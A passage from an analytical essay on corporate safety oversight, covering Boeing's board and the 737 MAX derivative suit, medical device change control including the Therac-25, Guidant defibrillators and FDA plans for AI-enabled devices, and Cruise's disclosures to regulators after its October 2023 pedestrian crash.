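FAA staff presented the estimate to an internal review board in Seattle on December 11. The agency refused to tell the committee which senior officials knew about it, and Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, said he was not familiar with the details. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the analysis never got "beyond the closed doors of the FAA and Boeing". His remark implies that somebody at Boeing had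 seen it. The stockholders also alleged that Boeing's own assessment had reached a similar conclusion, but there is no sign that the directors saw either analysis.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later said the agency had made the estimate to help decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS. At a congressional hearing covered by Aerospace America, he defended the decision not to ground the aircraft, saying the FAA had believed its emergency order was enough for the time being. Bahrami told the House committee that pilots were "part of the system". Both the FAA and Boeing were still relying on pilots as a safeguard, even though that safeguard had just failed.

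Both also expected the wait to be short. On November 27 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the new software might be ready in about six weeks. The software wasn't ready by then, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. The published accounts mention no stop rule, such as a date by which Boeing would ground the fleet if the software was still unfinished.

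When the FAA ordered the change to the flight manual, Muilenburg warned the chief financial officer that it must not become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries". The warning shows that the directors' main source of information about safety was also worried about sales, though it doesn't prove that he thought the aircraft was dangerous and sold it anyway.

The board's minutes and agendas record no discussion of grounding the MAX before the second crash. On March 12 Muilenburg told the directors that foreign regulators' decisions to ground the plane were driven by "public/political pressure, not by any new facts". The FAA grounded it the next day, and the board then discussed on a call whether Boeing should have grounded the fleet itself. Muilenburg later said that with better information "we would have grounded right after the first accident".

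### The duty of oversight

Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for business decisions that turn out badly. The 1996 *Caremark* decision opened a narrow exception for failures of oversight. Directors can be personally liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they had such a system and deliberately ignored it. In either case, they must have known they were neglecting their duty.

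In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule to an ice cream maker, Blue Bell, after contaminated products killed three people. Blue Bell had complied with some food safety regulations, but its board had no committee, regular discussion or reporting procedure for food safety. The court ruled that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are "mission critical" to the company.

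The claim in the MAX case belonged to Boeing, which had lost billions of dollars. Stockholders could sue on the company's behalf only by showing that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, since those directors could not fairly decide whether to sue themselves. Zurn ruled that the stockholders had met this test. On the facts they alleged, the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety and had ignored a plain warning, the Lion Air crash.

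The directors' lawyer could not point to any written rule requiring managers to report safety problems to the board. Zurn rejected the argument that directors had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. She reasoned that satisfying a regulator is management's routine work and does not show that the board itself monitored safety.

To show that directors knew they were falling short, Zurn relied partly on emails that Collins wrote after the second crash. In them, he proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality and recalled that every board meeting began with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device company where he and Calhoun had been directors. She also cited press interviews in which Calhoun said, falsely on the pleaded facts, that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet.

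The emails are weak evidence of bad faith. They show that two directors had seen a better system elsewhere, but Collins also wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. If courts treat such proposals as admissions, directors will have a reason not to put them in writing. Calhoun's statements are more damaging because he described the oversight that a responsible board would have done.

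Zurn dismissed two other claims. One challenged the board's decision to let Muilenburg retire with unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million instead of firing him for cause. She considered that decision a defensible way to avoid more bad publicity. The other was against Boeing's officers, including the managers who knew most about MCAS. It failed on a procedural point, because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue the officers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight.

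### The directors' side and the critics

The directors argued that they did have a system, which included the Audit Committee, the yearly risk review, internal audits, channels for ethics complaints and factory visits. They said that managers brought safety issues to the board when they deserved its attention, and that the Audit Committee had dealt with the FAA's questions about battery fires on the 787 Dreamliner. The weakness of this system is that managers chose what the board heard. They could not have hidden the battery fires from the directors, because the FAA had already grounded an entire fleet over them.

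A better point in the directors' favor is that the FAA, which had its own engineers and crash estimate, also let the MAX fly. Part-time directors could reasonably give weight to that decision. It helps explain why they accepted Muilenburg's assurances in November, but not why they still hadn't examined the aircraft's safety in February.

The missing minutes also hurt the directors. Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that if Boeing had produced no document helpful to them, none existed. *Boeing*, by Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, notes that when minutes didn't mention product safety, she inferred that nobody had discussed it. That inference is fair when deciding whether a case may continue, but directors sometimes ask questions that nobody writes down, and a trial could have revealed them.

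Critics object to this kind of liability in general. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge has called *Caremark* itself a mistake. One problem is hindsight, since stockholders sue only after a disaster. Another is that directors may protect themselves with paperwork. A board could follow the guidance of Weinstein and colleagues, who advise companies, and still learn nothing useful. They tell boards to name a committee for each critical risk and to record their oversight in the minutes, and they add that an oversight system need not prove effective as long as it reflects a good-faith effort.

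These are good reasons to keep the standard low, but it is already low. Boeing's directors would probably have satisfied it by having a safety committee that met regularly and asked sensible questions, even if that committee had failed to find the flaw in MCAS.

### The settlement

The directors settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, two months after the ruling. JD Supra, a legal news site, suggests that Zurn's harsh language may have encouraged them to settle but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know. The directors admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, and no court decided whether any of them had acted in bad faith.

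Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. It was about 1 percent of Boeing's 2020 estimate of the cost of the crisis, which was $20 billion excluding litigation. The directors may have suffered more from the publication of their emails than from the payment.

Boeing also agreed to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate, to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The ombudsman addressed a weakness in delegated approval, because engineers who worried about MCAS had lacked a safe way to raise concerns without going through their managers.

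### The board's reforms and the 2024 door-plug failure

The board had begun to change before the suit. Muilenburg first added safety figures to his monthly report on March 13, 2019, the day of the grounding, but these covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses among employees. In April the board created a temporary committee on airplane design and development, and spent more than two hours of its regular meeting on the MAX. The heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft briefed the directors for the first time.

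The temporary committee held 18 fact-finding sessions. Its chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, was the only director present at more than half of them. In August the board replaced the committee with a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and in September it created a company-wide safety organization to investigate employees' concerns and complaints of undue pressure. By late October, executives and the board were regularly receiving reports on product safety. Calhoun became chief executive in January 2020.

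On January 5, 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at the Renton factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets without recording it, and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. In 2025 it concluded that Boeing had not given factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Calhoun announced in March 2024 that he would step down.

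The new committee had existed for more than four years by then, so having one clearly wasn't enough. But a single failure doesn't show that the reforms were useless. The MCAS disaster began with a flawed design and a mistaken hazard rating, while the door plug came loose because of careless factory work and a missing record. Directors can't inspect factory work themselves, and nobody knows how many other problems the new reporting system caught.

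The manager who had feared for his family's safety in 2018 worked at the factory where the door plug error occurred. His warning was part of the lawsuit against the directors, so from then on they could no longer say that such complaints had never reached them. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. The panel had not investigated the door plug, but its finding suggests that Boeing had improved reporting to the board faster than it had improved communication with the people building the aircraft.

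## Approving changes and continued sale: medical devices

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing kept delivering aircraft while its engineers worked on a fix. Medical device makers face similar decisions more often, because they revise their products for years and learn of some faults only after patients are injured. They have to decide whether a change is safe to release, whether the FDA must review it first, and what to do about units already sold.

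### What the company decides for itself

US rules leave many of these decisions to the company but prescribe how it must make them. Since February 2, 2026, device makers have had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation. The regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for how manufacturers control design, production and complaints (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). FDA switched to a new inspection procedure the same day.

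At planned points in development, the company must hold a design review, a formal check of whether the design meets its requirements. The FDA's previous rule required at least one reviewer with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires people from the departments concerned and other specialists, but does not explicitly require any of them to be independent. Companies that followed the old rule already include an independent reviewer in their procedures and would be wise to keep one. The two men who approved the stronger MCAS at Boeing lacked this independence because they were running the program.

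An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the old regulation dealt with risk in one clause on design, while the new one includes risk management throughout. Manufacturers usually follow a second standard, ISO 14971, which the FDA recognizes. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with their own acceptance criteria. If a risk is too high, they should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as interlocks and alarms, and rely on warnings and training last. ISO 14971 sets no universal limits like the maximum failure probabilities for airliners.

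If the residual risk still exceeds the company's criteria and engineers cannot practicably reduce it, the company may weigh it against the medical benefit. The result depends on what the company compares the device with. Suppose an implant prevents 50 deaths among 1,000 patients, but a known fault in it causes one. The implant is clearly better than no treatment. But if a corrected version is available at no extra risk, using the faulty one causes an avoidable death without any added benefit.

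Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the FDA clears a product that is similar enough to an existing one. The manufacturer must make a new submission if a change to a device already on sale could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if the change greatly alters its intended use. The company first decides whether a change meets that test. If it decides the change does not, it records its reasons in its own files, which the FDA may not see until an inspection. Devices that need full approval, including implantable defibrillators, face stricter rules, but the company still classifies the change first. A company quietly correcting a dangerous fault has a reason to call the correction a routine improvement.

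### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

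The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the target area. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the electron position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

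An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing some code from older machines.

In March 1983 AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and assigns each a probability. AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and included computer failures only if they came from faulty hardware or random disturbances. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either number. If the second figure was a probability per hour, eleven machines each running 2,000 hours a year would, between them, select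 the wrong mode about once in 11,000 years.

The older machines' good record was misleading too, because it reflected their hardware interlocks as well as their software. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students used it. He traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which triggered a bug that the Therac-25 shared. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because the interlocks kept the beam off. Uber's mileage similarly reflected its operators as well as its software.

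In Tyler, Texas, the bug fatally injured two patients. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, corrected it to "e" for electron and quickly confirmed the other settings. The machine needed about eight seconds to adjust its magnets, and the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator made the correction later in those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Simulations put the first patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

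AECL had received several warnings by then.

| Overdose | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected malfunction was impossible; did not investigate when the patient sued in November |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, and modified it |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
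| March 1986, Tyler | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist had found it, and reported the accident to the FDA |
| January 1987, Yakima | Announced further changes; US and Canadian authorities advised against routine use |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that its new switch design had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, even though it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. The physicist in Yakima later wrote that, after such an improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident.

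A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not install it at the time. The regulators also wanted the machine to require a full reset after a dose-rate malfunction, because operators could resume treatment after many kinds of malfunction by pressing a single key. AECL only cut the number of times an operator could do this from five to three. Some machines displayed 40 malfunction messages in a day, so operators had learned to ignore them. The first Tyler patient was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key and fired the beam again. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

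In AECL's favor, its engineers had tried to reproduce the faults and failed, and doctors had at first accepted other explanations for the burns. But each hospital knew mainly about its own patients, and only AECL could compare reports from all the hospitals. US law did not require hospitals to report such injuries until 1990.

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. Hospitals were still using it in January 1987, when another patient in Yakima received an overdose while AECL was revising its plan for corrections. AECL eventually added hardware safeguards. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about AECL's management. The surviving records show what the company told hospitals, but not who decided to keep the machines running.

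### Guidant's defibrillators

Guidant understood the defect in its device much better than AECL had understood its own, but still chose not to tell doctors. The company made implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart and deliver a shock if it develops a deadly rhythm. In one model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, electricity could jump between parts inside the device and cause a short circuit, so the patient might not get a shock when it was needed.

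Guidant changed its manufacturing process in April 2002 to prevent this, found that it needed a second change, and introduced the revised device in November. It didn't recall the older stock. Doctors then implanted about 4,000 uncorrected units, including about 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its warehouse after the correction.

In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with one of the older units died while mountain biking. *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (The New York Times, 2005) reported that another patient with the same model had nearly died about two weeks earlier. Guidant wrote to doctors on May 25, as The New York Times was exposing the fault. The letter disclosed 25 other failures and advised against replacing the devices. In June Guidant recalled about 29,000 defibrillators of three models at the FDA's urging (Meier, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, 2005).

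Guidant then commissioned twelve outside experts to review its procedures. The panel had access to internal documents and chose which employees to interview, but it did not check whether the documents were complete (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006, *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation*).

The key decision-maker at Guidant was a product performance engineer, who received malfunction reports and judged whether they formed a "trend" that a committee should review. Guidant had three such positions for defibrillators, and at times only one was filled. The engineers did not have to consult a doctor. Two committees ranked above them, along with a group of senior officers who could recommend warning doctors.

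An engineer opened a trend for the Prizm short circuits in May 2002, after two failures, and the committee closed it in April 2003. Because the company had corrected the fault in new devices, the engineer who monitored later failures saw no need to reopen the trend, overlooking the patients who still had old devices. It was reopened in November 2004, after 21 failures. The chief medical officer of Guidant's heart-rhythm business had learned of the problem that March from a sales representative at a conference. The senior officers' group first met to discuss how to handle the problem publicly when the *Times* was about to report it.

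Senior managers got regular reports on all trends. Myerburg and colleagues suspected that these reports gave false reassurance, because many people received them and nobody raised an alarm.

Guidant's risk matrix put every life-threatening malfunction in the highest category, however rare. Under a separate policy, the company contacted doctors only if a device performed worse than expected or if Guidant could recommend a way to improve patients' outcomes.

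The first condition made a rare but deadly fault easy to miss. In 2005 Guidant's reliability standard for the Prizm family allowed 0.065 percent of devices to fail each month, not counting normal battery depletion. Over five years, that adds up to about 3.8 percent, or roughly 1,000 of 26,000 devices. The New York Times reported that Guidant knew of 28 short circuits among the 26,000 units made before the correction. Even if all 28 had blocked a lifesaving shock, they would have been less than 3 percent of the failures the standard allowed. In June 2005, the month of the recall, the Prizm 2 DR's overall failure rate was still lower than Guidant's own goal, which was about twice as strict as the standard.

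The true number of short circuits was probably higher. Some malfunctions appear only when a device delivers a shock, and families often bury patients before anyone suspects the implant. Myerburg and colleagues criticized Guidant because its calculations did not account for unreported failures.

Guidant argued that surgery to replace the devices would be more dangerous than leaving them in. For many patients this was a reasonable argument. The known failure rate was about one in 930, and a failure would be fatal only if the patient needed a shock. If surgery killed or seriously harmed even one patient in 500 (an invented figure), replacing every device could do more harm than good.

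But an average was not enough to decide the question for each patient, because someone who had already survived a cardiac arrest was more likely to need a shock than someone who had received the device as a precaution. Doctors could have weighed that difference if Guidant had told them about the fault.

The company also feared that a warning would lead to unnecessary operations, and some evidence supports this concern. In a survey of 37 doctors, the average share of devices removed after recent recalls ranged from 24 to 39 percent, depending on the model. Myerburg and colleagues thought doctors would replace fewer devices if manufacturers regularly gave them better information about risk.

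None of this justified implanting the 4,000 older units. Those patients were having surgery anyway and could have received a corrected device at no additional surgical risk. The known failure rate implied that about four of the 4,000 units would short-circuit.

In 2004 Guidant found a similar fault in a second model, the Contak Renewal defibrillator. This time the information reached senior managers sooner, and the company stopped shipping the affected devices on August 26. A committee still recommended selling the 283 units already in the field and another 85 on consignment. It argued that the predicted failure rate was too uncertain to ship more devices from the factory, but that the others could stay on sale because failures so far were within expectations. The panel called this reasoning inconsistent, since the devices had the same fault wherever they were stored.

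The committee also proposed telling the sales force that shortages were due to a manufacturing problem. In January 2005 it considered withdrawing the remaining devices. It noted that the alternative was to wait for conclusive statistics, by which time doctors would have implanted most or all of the devices, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot".

Myerburg and colleagues found that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as required. But Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, later pleaded guilty to two federal misdemeanors, one for a misleading report to the FDA about its changes to the Prizm 2 DR. In 2011 a court ordered it to pay more than $296 million.

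The panel advised Guidant to appoint a doctor responsible for patient safety and to set up an external review group of medical, engineering and statistical experts. It also recommended that when the company corrects a life-threatening fault, internal and external reviewers should promptly consider whether to stop shipments and retrieve the uncorrected units.

The panel said a single failure should go to the reviewers if it could kill or seriously injure someone, has a known or suspected cause and is likely to happen again. It rejected a fixed number of failures as the trigger for warning doctors. Judging each failure this way suits rare, deadly faults, because patients could die while the company waited for a fourth case. It also gives the company more room to argue that a failure won't recur, so the panel wanted reviewers who did not depend on sales.

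### Planning changes to AI-enabled devices

Manufacturers can retrain and revise AI software much more often than they redesign a defibrillator. The FDA has cleared at least 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78 percent of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Filing a new submission for every significant revision would be slow, and some manufacturers might delay useful improvements to avoid it.

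A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain revisions in advance. It has three parts, which Healthcare Dive summarizes:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for testing whether the changed device remains safe and effective
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the company will reduce the risks

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and plans to retrain it every year. In its plan, the company promises to test each new version on images it did not use for training, and to release the version only if it finds at least 92 percent of the collapsed lungs. If a version passes, the company can release it without another submission; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

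The FDA would need to ask how many images the test includes. If 200 of them show a collapsed lung and the software finds 184, it has scored 92 percent, but its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 87 to 95 percent. The software could also do well overall but badly on images from one brand of scanner, so the plan should set separate minimum scores for important groups.

The FDA reviews every change in the plan. If the company cannot resolve the FDA's objections, it can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may still authorize the device (RAPS, 2024). Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the company could not, for example, use this plan to start detecting lung cancer.

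Under these plans, an outside agency agrees to the acceptance criteria before anyone knows the results. This is an advantage over Waymo's process, in which the same board sets the targets and approves the release. But the device maker still runs the tests and decides whether a new version has passed. An approved plan also doesn't cover what to do if doctors discover an unexpected fault, which was the problem at both AECL and Guidant.

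Congress explicitly authorized predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2022, and an international forum of regulators published principles for adopting them in August 2026, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The FDA issued final guidance on the plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Most makers of these devices still don't use the plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), possibly because the plans are useful only for changes that would otherwise need a submission. Companies can already make smaller changes on their own judgment.

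### Early recalls and missing validation

A plan for later versions has limited value if the company never properly tested the first one. The 510(k) pathway does not require a manufacturer to test a device in a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. A recall may involve only a software update or new instructions, and does not always remove a device from use. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, had been involved in 182 recall events. Of these events, 43.4 percent occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause, diagnostic or measurement error, accounted for 109 events.

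Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But public companies may sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for sales.

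The researchers also counted each device in a recall separately, so the 182 events do not represent 182 separate faults. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, though the published excerpt of its reply identifies no specific error.

A later study makes the link between missing validation and recalls look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

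| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. Manufacturers had also recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, their model estimated that a typical combined device had a 4.9 percent chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for whether a device included hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result.

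A reported study is also a crude measure of good evidence. Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four had details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. A clinical study also may not show how people will use a device in practice. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues examined, the most frequently reported problems involved uses the manufacturer had not expected.

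## Fear for reputation: Cruise after the October 2023 crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Publicity dominated the company's response within hours, whereas Guidant's senior officers had turned to it late. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not told the state about the dragging.

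The day after the suspension, Cruise and its parent company, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. In January, Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC, along with an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Interviews and internal messages let the lawyers reconstruct many of Cruise's decisions to the minute.

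### What the car did

When the light turned green, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off in adjacent lanes. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

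Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. The Cruise car had correctly tracked both her and the Nissan, but its software had not predicted that she might end up in its lane. The car had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her.

The dragging was avoidable. Cruise's software rated the severity of each collision and chose a response to match, which in this case should have been an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the laser sensors that helped locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore chose a milder response, pulling over out of traffic. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled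 the edge of that lane.

The software never detected that the car was dragging someone. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it classified as a malfunction. Otherwise the car could have kept moving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

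### Who knew by the next morning

| Time on October 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise publishes a statement, before its press staff know about the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car moved after the impact, and says he believes the woman was underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that covers the dragging |
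| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full 45-second video, which shows it |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the public statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the California DMV |
| 12:40 p.m. | Senior leaders see the engineers' analysis and keep the fleet running |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, without the dragging |
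| 3:30 p.m. | City officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging |

Cruise could have learned about the car's movement sooner. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert staff until it had processed all the car's other data. Remote operators in Arizona had also noticed the movement, according to interview notes, but Cruise didn't interview them until the following week.

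More than 100 employees had the information before the first meeting with a regulator, but some who needed it did not. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he went into the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging. Two of the four employees who briefed city officials that afternoon saw the full video for the first time during the meeting.

### What Cruise told reporters

Early news reports and the fire department's announcement blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a legitimate complaint and a video to support it. Its managers also felt overwhelmed. Shortly before midnight, a vice president wrote that the company was "under siege" and "drowning". Cruise later counted 165 news items about the crash, more than for any previous incident.

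Cruise showed reporters a video that ended at about the moment its own car hit the woman. Press staff also told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterward. The staff didn't know this statement was wrong when they drafted it at 12:16 a.m. Senior press staff had learned the truth by the end of the 6:45 a.m. meeting, but the department kept repeating the statement to reporters into the afternoon. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published it.

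One person involved in the discussion told Quinn Emanuel that leaders feared they would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Another employee wrote that the leaders were leaning toward sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The vice president of communications argued that Cruise was informing its regulators and had no obligation to the press. A company can reasonably tell reporters less than it tells regulators, but that doesn't justify repeating a false statement.

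On October 5 a Forbes reporter told Cruise that a city politician had described the dragging, and asked to see the video. Cruise decided not to respond to the claim, to avoid another round of coverage. Forbes published the claim the next day. The sentence about the complete stop stayed in Cruise's prepared material until October 13, when a lawyer objected.

### What regulators saw

Cruise planned to play the full video to regulators and wait for questions. Staff chose it over a shorter one so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything. Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case the agency asked about it.

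Wood presented the video from home over a poor connection, and it repeatedly froze or went blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. None of the six Cruise employees mentioned the dragging. One of the company's lawyers wrote afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that Cruise would send the full video, which it did at 1:40 p.m.

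Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. Most Cruise participants who remembered the video said Wood played the full version, again with interruptions. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Cruise concedes that nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence, mostly secondhand, that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had missed it.

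At 3:30 p.m. the connection worked, and police, fire and transportation officials from the city replayed the video as many as six times. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Nobody then called NHTSA or the DMV to make sure they had understood this too.

Cruise had another chance to disclose the dragging in its written report to NHTSA, which called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but left it out. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it to two lawyers who did. The reviewers adjusted the wording, for example changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise omitted it from the ten-day update as well and included it only on November 3, after GM pressed for a fuller account.

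Cruise's dealings with the CPUC are also in dispute. The company's representative says he offered by phone to show the video on October 3, but the commission's analyst swore that he did not. A Cruise executive's comment from October 10, before the dispute began, supports the company's account. Another commission employee swore in a declaration filed with the CPUC that they had received no offer of video from Cruise, but that person had dealt with the company only through a written data request and could not say what happened on the phone.

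### Keeping the fleet on the road

At the 12:40 p.m. meeting, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a quick software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

According to Cruise, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If its fleet drove 100,000 miles a week (an invented figure) and had one such crash per five million miles, the chance of another in the next three weeks would be about 6 percent. But as with Uber's one death, the true rate could plausibly have been more than five times higher, which would raise the chance to about 28 percent.

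The overall record was also poor evidence of how a car would behave after hitting a pedestrian, which was what worried the engineers. Millions of miles without such a collision showed only that they were rare, and the one relevant case had ended badly.

Instead of grounding its cars, Cruise might have been able to make them stay where they were after any collision until a remote operator had checked for people underneath. More cars would then have blocked traffic, which San Francisco was already complaining about. The software update that Cruise later announced would have kept the car stationary in the October 2 crash.

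### From the DMV's request to the suspension

On October 10 the DMV asked for the full video with all nine camera views. Cruise instead made a longer video with six views and showed it on October 13. This video lacked the angles that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

Three days later, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol accused Cruise of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

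The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's permits on October 24. It considered the car's behavior after the collision unsafe, and it said Cruise had hindered its oversight by not disclosing that behavior. Cruise might therefore have lost its permits even if it had explained everything on October 3. But it would have been in a much better position to ask for time to fix the software, as Vogt did in a last-minute call to the DMV's director.

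### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and discussed the dragging with city officials, so it could hardly have expected to hide it from the DMV. That is good evidence against an organized plan, but weaker evidence about individual employees, who could have kept quiet and hoped that nobody would ask.

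Cruise and GM paid for the report and gave Quinn Emanuel's lawyers unlimited access to staff and files. But the lawyers interviewed no regulators, and some contractors who had been at the scene refused to talk or did not respond. The lawyers could see who had opened the incident database but not who had looked at the photographs.

In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), San Francisco said that the two reports Cruise had commissioned were inaccurate and incomplete, and that the company's meeting with city officials did not prove its good faith. The city also said that Cruise's intent was irrelevant to whether it had broken the CPUC's rule on candor.

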